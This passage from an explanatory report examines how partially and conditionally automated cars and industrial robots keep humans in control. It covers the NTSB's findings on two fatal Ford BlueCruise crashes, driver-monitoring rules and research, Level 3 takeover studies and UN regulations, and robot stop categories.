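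Police saw no signs that the Ford driver was intoxicated. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas standard for impairment, which may explain why he had stopped there.

### The Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on a motorway in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. It was travelling at 117 km/h through roadworks with a limit of 72. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

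This time the monitoring system recorded the driver's gaze on the windscreen for the last 5 seconds before the crash. A photograph its camera took 2 seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put a driver of similar height in the same position in a stationary Mach-E and had him look at a phone. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera sits below the top of the wheel, so it couldn't see most of the phone. The system also estimates only the direction of the driver's gaze, so it can't distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road beyond it.

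The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, and cannabis may have impaired her further. The monitor wasn't designed to detect impairment or drowsiness. Ford had a separate system that detected drowsiness from irregular steering, so it worked only when the driver was steering.

A better monitor might not have prevented this crash. The road curved, and at her speed the first stopped car would have been in view for 5 seconds at most, compared with nearly 8 at the speed limit. A car ahead of her swerved round it at the last moment and may have hidden it for part of those 5 seconds.

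### What the rest of the car allowed

Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars but did not activate in either. In Philadelphia, the combined radar and camera data first showed a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, below the 5 required for braking. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems of this type to recognise a stationary vehicle at high speed at night. The adaptive cruise control also did not slow for stationary vehicles at these speeds. That left the driver as the only real safeguard against hitting a stopped car, with only the monitoring system to check that the driver was paying attention.

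Ford had left other protections optional. Drivers could switch off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, although the braking came back on the next time they started the car. Switching it off played no part in either crash, but it removes a layer of protection when drivers are most likely to look away. BlueCruise worked hands-free up to 129 km/h and, with hands on the wheel, up to 182 km/h. A version of cruise control that follows the speed limit was also optional, and drivers could set it to exceed the limit by up to 32 km/h. The Philadelphia driver was exceeding the limit by more than that.

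From September 2029, a US standard will require automatic emergency braking on most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 100 km/h, including at night. Between 100 and 145 km/h, the system must still brake, but the standard sets no minimum for how much it must slow the car. A designer could use these figures to cap the speed of partial automation, so that the car steers itself only at speeds where it can also brake in time to avoid a stationary vehicle.

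In April 2026 letters, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to warn drivers when their short looks away from the road add up, to distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active. The NTSB can only recommend these changes, and it asked for a reply within 90 days. Ford responded publicly that it remained committed to safety and would seriously consider the recommendations (Skores, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). It added that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This doesn't contradict the NTSB, which criticized the design of a monitoring system that worked as Ford intended.

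Ford's earlier claim that both drivers ignored warnings for about 30 seconds fits the records less well. The Philadelphia driver received a warning 26 seconds before impact, and her eyes were back on the road within 3 seconds. The San Antonio driver received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and he must have looked up after the second, since the car did not escalate it. Both drivers apparently looked up long enough to stop the warnings, then stopped watching the road again.

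### Why a short glance should not reset the timer

Ford's timer reset whenever the system detected a glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds. Suppose a driver looks away for 4 seconds, then back for 0.5, and repeats this for the whole trip. The driver's eyes are off the road 89% of the time, but the car never warns them because the timer never reaches the 5 seconds needed to trigger a warning.

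A monitor can instead track the time a driver spends looking away across several looks. AttenD, an algorithm that the Swedish researchers Kircher and Ahlström published in 2009, gives the driver a 2-second buffer. The buffer drains while the driver looks away and refills at the same rate, after a 0.1-second delay, while the driver looks at the road. The driver counts as distracted when the buffer is empty. When the driver looks at a mirror or the speedometer, the buffer takes an extra second to start draining. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, uses a simpler method. It expects a warning when looks away add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. It also limits a single look away to 3 seconds.

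The table shows when each rule first produces a warning, for this driver and for one who looks away for 1.5 seconds at a time.

| Rule | 4 s away, 0.5 s back | 1.5 s away, 0.5 s back |
|---|---|---|
| Ford: one look of 5 s | Never | Never |
| Euro NCAP: one look of 3 s | After 3 s | Never |
| Euro NCAP: 10 s in any 30 s | After 11 s | After 13 s |
| AttenD: 2 s store | After 2 s | After 2.9 s |

The second driver's eyes are off the road 75% of the time, and only the two rules that add up glances detect it.

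Perception research is also evidence against a reset after 0.2 seconds. In one experiment that the NTSB cites, half of the clips contained a hazard, and people needed about 0.25 to 0.45 seconds of road video to spot hazards with 80% accuracy. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, which is still more often than a driver expects them on a quiet motorway. People who saw the scenes briefly missed 57% of the obvious hazards.

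In San Antonio, the last warning came 8 seconds before the crash, after the driver had looked away for at least 5 seconds. AttenD would have warned him at least 3 seconds earlier, when the Honda was still more than 350 metres ahead. He might have looked up and then back at the screen, as he did after Ford's warning, but his next few glances at it would have made AttenD warn him again almost at once.

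### What the rules and ratings require

| Rule or rating | Status | When the car should warn |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 171 (in force since September 2024) | Binding on Level 2 systems in countries that apply it | Eyes away for 5 seconds; in the original version, also when the hands leave the wheel |
| EU distraction-warning rule | Binding on all new cars since July 2026 | Looking down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h |
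| Euro NCAP protocol (October 2025) | Voluntary, but needed for top ratings | One look of more than 3 seconds, 10 seconds in any 30, or phone use |
| IIHS ratings (March 2024) | Voluntary | Two kinds of alert within 20 seconds, and a third kind or a slowdown within 35 |
| US federal law | No requirement | |

The UN rule also requires the car to escalate its warnings, respond if the driver stays inactive, and keep the system off for the rest of the trip after prolonged inattention. The EU rule is narrower, but it applies even when the automation is off.

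Euro NCAP sets the strictest limits on looking away, and they would have triggered a warning for the San Antonio driver. According to the NTSB, he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That total includes a look that mostly came before the 30 seconds began, but the remaining 10 seconds or so are still enough for a warning. The protocol might not have helped in Philadelphia, because the phone positions that the NTSB lists from it are on the left and right of the steering wheel (9 to 11 o'clock and 1 to 3 o'clock), and that driver seems to have held her phone at the top.

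IIHS has looser time limits but judges more of the design. It wants a system to check both gaze and hands, lock out drivers who persistently ignore warnings, and not work when the seat belt is unfastened or emergency braking is off. In its first ratings, in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal, and only Lexus Teammate acceptable. BlueCruise was among the 11, so the NTSB's remark that IIHS rated it favourably can only be true relative to other weak systems. In April 2025 IIHS raised the speed of its separate emergency braking test to 69 km/h, still far below the speeds of the two Fords.

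A carmaker can therefore meet one of these standards and fail another. A sensible design would combine the strictest relevant parts: Euro NCAP's count of repeated glances, the UN rule's lockout, and IIHS's condition that emergency braking stays on.

### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla sent an over-the-air software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering on roads other than motorways, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to respond.

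NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and found 211 in which the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver could have avoided. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least 5 seconds, and in 19 of those for at least 10. The agency blamed the combination of Autopilot's weak driver-engagement system and the few limits on where drivers could use it.

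NHTSA opened a new inquiry at the same time into whether the recall had worked. Part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could easily reverse it. The agency later identified 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, found that drivers could still use Autopilot with the cabin camera covered.

Nobody has published how far the updated cars drove with Autopilot on or how attentive their drivers were, so the twenty crashes don't prove that the update failed. The optional settings are a clearer flaw, because the drivers who most need a restriction are the most likely to turn it off.

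### Do warnings change what drivers do?

Warnings reliably get drivers to do what the car measures, such as putting their hands on the wheel. The car had twice reminded the San Antonio driver to do this earlier in the trip, and both times he did so within 2 seconds. Drivers in the IIHS study of Autopilot also reacted quickly, but many did other things between reminders.

Drivers can also watch the road and still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), people supervised a very reliable automated car on a test track until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle, mostly because they expected the car to deal with it. A gaze monitor would not have detected the problem, which was that these drivers misunderstood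 what the car could do.

Monitoring can still help despite these results. The San Antonio driver would have had a far better chance if he had been looking ahead, and 72% of the drivers in Victor's study avoided the obstacle. The results suggest that designers should make the check hard to pass without watching the road. A 2-second look is harder to fake than a nudge of the wheel or a 0.2-second glance. The consequences for the driver should also become more serious with each warning, because drivers soon cancel a reminder out of habit if they can do so every time it appears.

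A 2024 IIHS comparison, which the NTSB cites, found that Nissan and BMW models with partial automation did not crash less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. If that holds for newer systems, inattentive drivers who are locked out of the automation would lose some convenience but little safety, even if they drive no better without it, provided that emergency braking stays on. The comparison covered cars from 2013 to 2019, so it doesn't settle the question for current ones.

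### False alarms and privacy

Stricter limits produce more unnecessary warnings. Suppose a monitor checks attentive drivers every 10 seconds and wrongly judges them inattentive in one check in 1,000. In 300 hours of driving, about a year's worth for many people, it would give 108 false warnings. Drivers may then ignore the warnings, cover the camera or switch the system off.

Some errors come from measurement. Ford's gaze estimate can be off by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 6.5 cm at the bottom of the windscreen. Other errors come from judging a glance without considering the driving situation. Ford counts drivers as attentive only when they look at the windscreen, so it classifies a careful look over the shoulder before a lane change as distraction and a blank stare ahead as attention.

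Monitoring also means filming people in their own cars. Ford's system stored a picture of each driver's face taken 2 seconds before the crash, and both cars had been sending Ford records of when the driver looked away. Owners had to agree to share data when they first activated BlueCruise, but they could later withdraw and keep using it. The NTSB needed Ford's help and special tools to read the data stored in the cars, and it wants US rules to require more recording.

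EU law, by contrast, requires distraction-warning systems to process images inside the car, delete the data immediately and give no third party access. This protects drivers from insurers and employers, but could also deprive investigators of the kind of evidence that revealed both faults in Ford's monitor. One compromise would be to save the last 30 seconds of gaze zones and warnings, without images, and only after a crash. That record would have shown the repeated glances in San Antonio, but not the phone in Philadelphia.

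### Monitoring that takes account of the road

A contextual driver monitoring system compares the driver's behaviour with what is happening outside the car. It might allow a long mirror check before a lane change but warn much sooner if the driver hasn't looked at a car braking ahead. Cabrall and colleagues found that about 70% or more of the influential studies they surveyed, in driving and other fields, recommended using information from the surroundings in some way to keep supervisors engaged. But such a system can only compare the driver's gaze with hazards the car has detected. Neither Ford detected the stopped car in time, so a contextual system would still have needed a general limit on how long the driver could look away.

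NHTSA plans to test a prototype with 48 drivers in a simulator, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026). The prototype will also use how the car is handling and the driver's heart rate, which would add health data to the privacy problem. Each participant will make four ten-minute drives with either the contextual or a conventional system, while reading out strings of numbers from a tablet. On the last drive, they will have to brake or otherwise act to avoid a collision. They will also rate how useful and annoying the warnings are.

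The study should show whether drivers find contextual warnings more acceptable, but it is small for measuring safety. If 24 people used each system and 12 crashed with the conventional one but only 6 with the contextual one, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. Forty minutes in a simulator is also too short to show whether drivers would learn to satisfy the monitor.

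## Hand control back to a driver who has stopped watching

At Level 3, the driver may watch a film while the car drives, so warnings about inattention no longer make sense. The difficulty comes when the car issues a takeover request and a driver who hasn't looked at the road for half an hour has to take control. The designer has to decide how early to issue the request, how to tell whether the driver is ready, and what the car does if the driver doesn't respond.

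### From the request to steady driving

A takeover has seven stages:

1. The driver notices the request.
2. The driver looks up from the phone, book or screen.
3. The driver puts down anything they are holding and moves their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals.
4. The driver works out where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and why the car needs help.
5. The driver decides what to do.
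6. The driver brakes, steers or simply carries on.
7. The driver steadies the car in its lane and at a suitable speed.

The stages overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking around. In simulators, people with free hands typically reach the wheel within about two seconds, a practised movement that requires no knowledge of the traffic. Understanding the scene takes longer because the driver has to look through the windscreen and into several mirrors, and has to watch another car for a while to judge its speed.

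Lu, Coster and de Winter measured this delay in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars on a plan and rate their relative speeds. Placement improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A safe takeover can take less time than this because a driver doesn't need to know about every car on the road. But a driver who grips the wheel after two seconds and changes lane straight away probably doesn't know how fast the car behind is approaching.

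Drivers take longer still to steady the car. In *Transition to manual*, a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. A sensor that detects hands on the wheel therefore registers a takeover well before the driver's steering is stable.

### Fast takeovers and good ones

Researchers usually define takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering. They judge takeover quality by how close the car then comes to a collision, how hard it brakes, how far it swerves and whether the driver checks the mirrors.

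Drivers can take over sooner but drive worse. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) had distracted drivers in a simulator take over either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers with 5 seconds decided and acted sooner, but they generally drove worse. A designer who compared only reaction times would have preferred the shorter warning.

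Experiments then usually gave drivers a time budget of 7 seconds between the request to take over and the moment the car would reach the hazard. Gold and colleagues had shown only that 7 seconds was better than 5 for one kind of hazard, not that it was enough for nearly everyone.

Drivers who take over at their own pace are slower and vary more. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 113 km/h when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in the longest of those times. Some of the slow drivers may have been careful because they had no reason to hurry, and might have responded faster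 if they had needed to.

The largest comparison is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies. The 520 average takeover times it compiled ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration. They responded later if they had been doing a visual task, and later still if they were holding a device. Takeover times also varied more in conditions with longer averages, so a task that slows the typical driver slows the slowest drivers by more.

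Each figure in that range is an average over a group, so individual drivers vary even more than the range suggests. The practice effect is also a reason for caution, because a person in an experiment expects each request and may take control nine times in an hour, while an owner may go months without a request.

A designer has to plan for the slowest responses. Suppose a fleet of Level 3 cars issues a million takeover requests a year and gives drivers 10 seconds to respond. If 1% of responses take longer than that, drivers would run out of time 10,000 times a year, even if the average response took only 4 seconds.

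### Should the time budget adapt to the driver?

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) looked at the time drivers had left after they responded, which they call the takeover buffer. A driver who has 7 seconds and responds after 2 has a 5-second buffer to get round the hazard.

In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 people rode in an automated car at 100 km/h while doing memory tasks of varying difficulty. Seven seconds before the car would have hit an obstacle, it beeped and told them to take over, and they had to change lanes. Each driver did this nine times, with 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre of road. Nobody crashed. Heavier traffic worsened all six measures, which included braking, steering, closeness to a collision and how risky the takeover felt. A harder memory task brought drivers closer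 to a collision and made the takeover feel riskier, but had no significant effect on how sharply they braked or steered.

Drivers with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds did best, but the experimenters never varied the buffer. The time budget was always 7 seconds, so these drivers had responded within 1 or 2 seconds, and quick responders may also be better drivers or may have faced easier traffic. The finding that the benefit levels off after 5 seconds also comes from a very narrow range, because no buffer could exceed 7 seconds.

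The drivers' own preferences are more useful. Most wanted more than 7 seconds, and the time they wanted rose with the time they had taken to respond:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who responds in 2 seconds would want about 7.9 seconds in total, and one who responds in 6 seconds would want 11.3. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds, which by this formula would satisfy anyone who responds within about 4.5 seconds.

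Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is more. Oddly, a driver predicted to need 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds to take over, while a slightly slower one at 3.1 would get only 8.4. The rule's average error in matching drivers' stated preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds. But most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed 9 seconds might have done as well, and nobody in the experiment drove with the adaptive rule.

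Adaptation also depends on correctly predicting how long slow drivers will take to respond. If the car predicts 2 seconds and the driver needs 9, a personal time budget is worse than a long fixed one. A safer version would use the prediction only to lengthen a fixed minimum.

### Does the driver's state or the hazard matter more?

Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, tested 38 drivers in a simulator with two hazards: a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, and a crashed vehicle blocking a lane. Before each request to take over, the drivers did nothing, held a conversation or did a spoken memory task. After first touching the controls, drivers took about 15 seconds to get past the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to get past the crashed vehicle. The mental tasks made no significant difference.

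Distraction may still be harmful. The measurement began with the driver's first action, so it left out any delay in noticing the request or looking up. Both tasks left the eyes free, whereas the meta-analysis found the longest delays with visual tasks and handheld devices. The estimates were also so imprecise that the memory task could have added or removed more than 2 seconds without the study detecting it. The difference between the hazards is partly due to the time a driver needs to brake to a standstill for a pedestrian. Still, the result is a good reason not to base a single time budget on experiments with one kind of obstacle.

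The risk of a collision can keep rising after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars and analysed 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or behind another vehicle. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of those 2,031 cases, time to collision (the time until impact if neither vehicle changed speed) fell lower in the 5 seconds after switch-off than in the 5 seconds before. Where drivers braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after switch-off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts had not resolved within 5 seconds.

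Some of this is geometry, because when one car is closing on another, the time to collision keeps falling until the braking is strong enough to reverse it. The figure therefore does not show that the drivers reacted badly. The drivers were also supposed to be watching, and many acted without a takeover request. A driver who had been watching a film would start out understanding less about the traffic. The records support a modest design rule: the car should keep its collision warnings and emergency braking active after it hands over control, and engineers should judge the takeover by the seconds that follow.

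### What a car can foresee at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond and the car then brakes at a moderate 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 163 metres and 9 seconds to stop. A car that waits the full 10 seconds at constant speed before braking must therefore detect the problem at least 524 metres ahead.

No designer can count on sensors to recognise every obstacle at that distance. Suppose the sensors reliably recognise a stationary vehicle at 200 metres, which the car would reach in 5.5 seconds. The table shows how hard the car must brake to stop in time if it first waits for the driver.

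| Time spent waiting | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 200 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 2 s | 128 m | 5.1 m/s² |
| 3 s | 92 m | 7.1 m/s² |
| 4 s | 56 m | 11.7 m/s² |

Ordinary tyres on a dry road can slow a car at about 9 or 10 m/s², so after waiting 4 seconds for the driver, the car can no longer stop in time. If it brakes at once, it can stop fairly gently. The car must therefore respond to the obstacle without waiting for the driver, and it can ask for help once it has slowed down.

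The same comparison sorts other events:

| Event | Likely notice | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Its motorway exit | Minutes | Announce the handover early, then request it |
| Roadworks | Minutes if the map data are current, seconds if not | Request, and slow down if it learns of them late |
| Rain getting heavier | Half a minute or more | Slow to a speed at which it can stop within the distance it sees, and request |
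| A failed sensor | None | Keep driving on the remaining sensors while it requests |
| A stationary vehicle | About 5 seconds | Brake or steer round it without waiting |
| A car cutting in | 1 or 2 seconds | Brake without waiting |

The failed sensor places the heaviest demand on the hardware. At 130 km/h, the backup sensors, brakes and steering have to work for about 19 seconds, long enough to wait for the driver and then stop. This is much easier at lower speeds. At 60 km/h, the car travels 167 metres in 10 seconds and needs only another 35 metres to stop.

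In many laboratory experiments, including those of Gold and Liang, drivers have to take over with an obstacle 5 to 7 seconds ahead. By the reasoning above, a Level 3 car has to deal with such an obstacle itself. These experiments are good evidence of how people act under pressure, but designers shouldn't use them to decide how much notice to give before a motorway exit, when the car can offer a minute or more. Liang and colleagues likewise limit their proposal to situations that aren't time-critical.

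### Getting the driver's attention and checking that it has returned

A light or written message can explain what the car needs, but a driver who is looking at a phone may miss it. Sound reaches people wherever they are looking, though headphones or loud music can drown it out, and deaf drivers need an alternative. Vibration in the seat works in a noisy cabin and doesn't disturb passengers, but it conveys almost no information and a rough road can mask it. *Driver response times to auditory, visual, and tactile take-over requests* (Petermeijer, Doubek and de Winter, 2017), a simulator study with 101 participants, found that drivers responded more slowly to a visual signal than to sound or vibration. Azimi and colleagues cite evidence that combining signals generally brings faster and more reliable responses than any single signal.

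It makes sense for the car to interrupt the driver with sound and vibration and give a short instruction. If the driver is watching a film on the car's own screen, the car can also stop the film and show the request to take over there. It can't do this with a book or, usually, a phone.

When an event can be predicted well in advance, the car can split the request in two. A first message, such as "Motorway ends in one minute", lets the driver finish a sentence and put the laptop away. The second message is the request to act. According to Liang and colleagues, *Effects of time interval and request modality on driver takeover responses* (2025) found that drivers preferred 7 seconds between the messages, and that with 9 seconds they paid more attention to what they had been doing before. Warnings that come much too early can also seem like false alarms. The first message should therefore give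 the time remaining, and the car should check that the driver has begun to prepare.

Before handing over control, the car should confirm that the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the traffic. A camera can check where the driver is looking, with the weaknesses that Ford's monitor showed, but it can't detect whether the driver has understood the scene. The designer can require more than a single glance, such as a look at the mirror on the side where the driver will need to move. If the check fails, the car keeps driving and repeats the request.

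A driver who sees a hazard the car has missed needs to take over at once, but a strict check could prevent this if the driver is looking at the hazard through a side window. The check should therefore apply to planned handovers and not block a firm, deliberate override.

### UN Regulation No. 157

The first international rules for Level 3 cars cover automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorways and similar roads. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) entered into force on 22 January 2021 and at first limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h, as well as automatic lane changes. The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand and sets out the sequence in detail:

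1. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as an exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event or a failure, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem.
2. The request starts with a visual signal plus sound or vibration. Within 4 seconds it must become more insistent and include a vibration or similar signal that the driver can feel.
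3. The car continues to drive throughout. It may slow down, but it generally may not stop unless the traffic requires it.
4. If the driver hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, which normally can't begin until 10 seconds after the request. A severe failure allows it to start immediately.
5. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over while it does so.

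The car must wait at least 10 seconds before the automatic stop, but the driver may take over sooner. If a collision is imminent, the wait doesn't apply, and the regulation requires the car to brake or steer by itself.

When the car asks the driver to take over, holding the wheel ends the automation only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Steering firmly enough to override the system ends the automation without that confirmation. This lets a driver who has seen a danger take control, but it also lets a startled driver do so before understanding the situation. Emergency braking and similar safety systems must stay on after the handover, which fits the pattern Wang and Zhou found.

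The car must also check between takeover requests that the driver is able to respond, so a driver can read for an hour but can't sleep. It must detect at least two signs within 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if that doesn't help, it must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds.

The regulation gives engineers clear numbers, but 10 seconds is shorter than the slowest responses that Eriksson and Stanton recorded. Drivers who respond that slowly have to rely on the car to stop safely.

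### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems in general. The first, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The second, a Global Technical Regulation that GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 26, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

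Neither regulation had taken effect as binding law by early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, and it enters into force on the date of adoption, so it will probably take effect at the end of January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation has no single date on which it becomes binding. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and can give notice with reasons if it decides it can't.

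*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, describes how the new rules divide automated driving features into those that need a fallback user and those that don't. If a feature needs one, the car must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If the person is missing or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the rules' term for a minimal risk condition.

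Part of the readiness check concerns where the user looks. The draft referred to the user looking at "a driving task relevant area", and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a proposal to change "a" to "the" and explain the phrase in guidance. The area would consist of the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, and the user might need to have looked at one zone or several, depending on the situation. GlobalAutoRegs shows the new wording in a later set of amendments. The choice of zones matters because, if a look at the instruments were enough, a driver could pass the check by reading the takeover message without having seen the road.

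The guidance will probably arrive after the rule it explains. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum could adopt it in March 2027 at the earliest, about two months after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect. The guidance may still change. One proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let a car hand control to the fallback user when a road-safety agent gives it instructions. That is reasonable if the car has stopped or has plenty of time, but a poor choice if a police officer is waving traffic across a junction and the fallback user has just looked up from a book.

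The new rules also rely less on fixed numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a session report in which Japan's representative says the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that manufacturers must manage foreseeable misuse and transitions between automated and manual driving. Relying less on fixed numbers lets a company choose a time budget that suits its car, but an approval authority then has to judge whether the company's evidence covers slow drivers, and an average from a simulator would not be enough.

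### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

One argument for skipping Level 3 draws on the evidence about people. A fallback user is allowed to lose track of the road but must return to it quickly, and these demands conflict. Young and Stanton's cliff-edge principle rejects such arrangements for that reason. The engineering argument is that a car able to reach a safe stop without help everywhere in its domain is close to Level 4 and hardly needs a fallback user. If the car can't do that, a person who may be slow to respond is the only protection in the places where it fails.

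Google's experience influenced many engineers. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project, said in 2017 that Google had dropped a motorway driving system after filming employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 90 km/h. Those employees were supposed to be watching the road, so the episode is better evidence against Level 2 automation, which requires drivers to do so, than against Level 3.

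Manufacturers who favour Level 3 make that comparison themselves. A Level 3 car has to detect the stationary vehicle that both Fords missed and, unlike a Level 2 car, must warn the driver before it hands back control. Drivers can also use the time for other things, which manufacturers cannot honestly promise with Level 2. Responsibility is clearer too. Mercedes has said that it accepts liability for the car's driving while its system is on, provided the driver meets the remaining duties.

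Under Regulation No. 157, the car stops if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. A failure to respond therefore no longer means an immediate crash, which weakens the strongest objection to Level 3, although stopping in a live motorway lane is also dangerous. A driver may still respond too fast, take the wheel firmly and steer into a lane that isn't clear. The case for Level 3 is therefore strongest where speeds are low, the car's sensors reach far enough ahead for it to stop, and most handovers come with minutes of notice.

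The cars that reached customers fit this description. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons with a traffic-jam system in Japan from 2021. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot for the S-Class and the electric EQS in Germany in 2022, and later in Nevada and California. In Germany it first worked at up to 60 km/h, and a 2025 version works at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. BMW offered a system for up to 60 km/h in the 7 Series from 2024. In December 2025, Chinese regulators approved two models, from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox brand, for designated operators to use on specified roads, but not for general sale to private buyers.

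In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes would drop Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, from the revised S-Class because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to build. A system that works only in dense motorway traffic saves many drivers little time, yet it needs costly backup sensors, brakes and steering. Level 2 systems, meanwhile, are doing more of the driving. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, criticises UN changes that widen what these systems may do in Europe while the driver remains responsible. General Motors and Ford have both announced eyes-off systems for 2028, so the retreat from Level 3 may be temporary. For now, carmakers can sell cars that appear to drive themselves nearly everywhere, but that lack the 10 seconds of warning and the automatic stop that Level 3 requires.

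## Stop, take over and restart an industrial robot

Unlike a car on a motorway, a robot arm bolted to a factory floor can usually stop safely where it is, so factories rely on stopping as their main override. This works well while a fence keeps people away from the arm. Relying on stopping becomes harder when someone has to work inside the fence or share the floor with the robot. Some robots also fall over or drop their load when they lose power.

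### Stopping the arm

A person triggers an emergency stop to avert harm, normally by pressing a red button on a yellow background. The safety system triggers a protective stop automatically, for example when someone opens a gate or interrupts a light curtain (a set of light beams across an opening). A robot needs separate connections for the two, according to the guide to industrial robots from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The guide predates the 2025 revision of the main robot safety standard, so some details may be out of date.

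IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories:

| Category | What happens | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control cuts power to the motors at once, and mechanical brakes hold the joints | Does not depend on the drive electronics | Wears the brakes |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm under control, then the control cuts their power | Spares the machine | Depends on the drive electronics until the arm has stopped |
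| 2 | The motors slow the arm and stay powered | Allows a quick restart | The arm could move again, so a safety function must monitor the standstill |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. A protective stop can also be category 2 if the control system safely monitors that the robot stays still.

If the electronics fail during a category 1 stop, the arm may coast or accelerate. A timer limits the damage by cutting the power after a set interval. If the interval is 0.5 seconds and the arm keeps moving at 1 metre per second, it travels half a metre before the power goes off, and further while the brakes stop it. Newer controls also compare the arm's speed with the expected braking curve, so they can detect the failure sooner.

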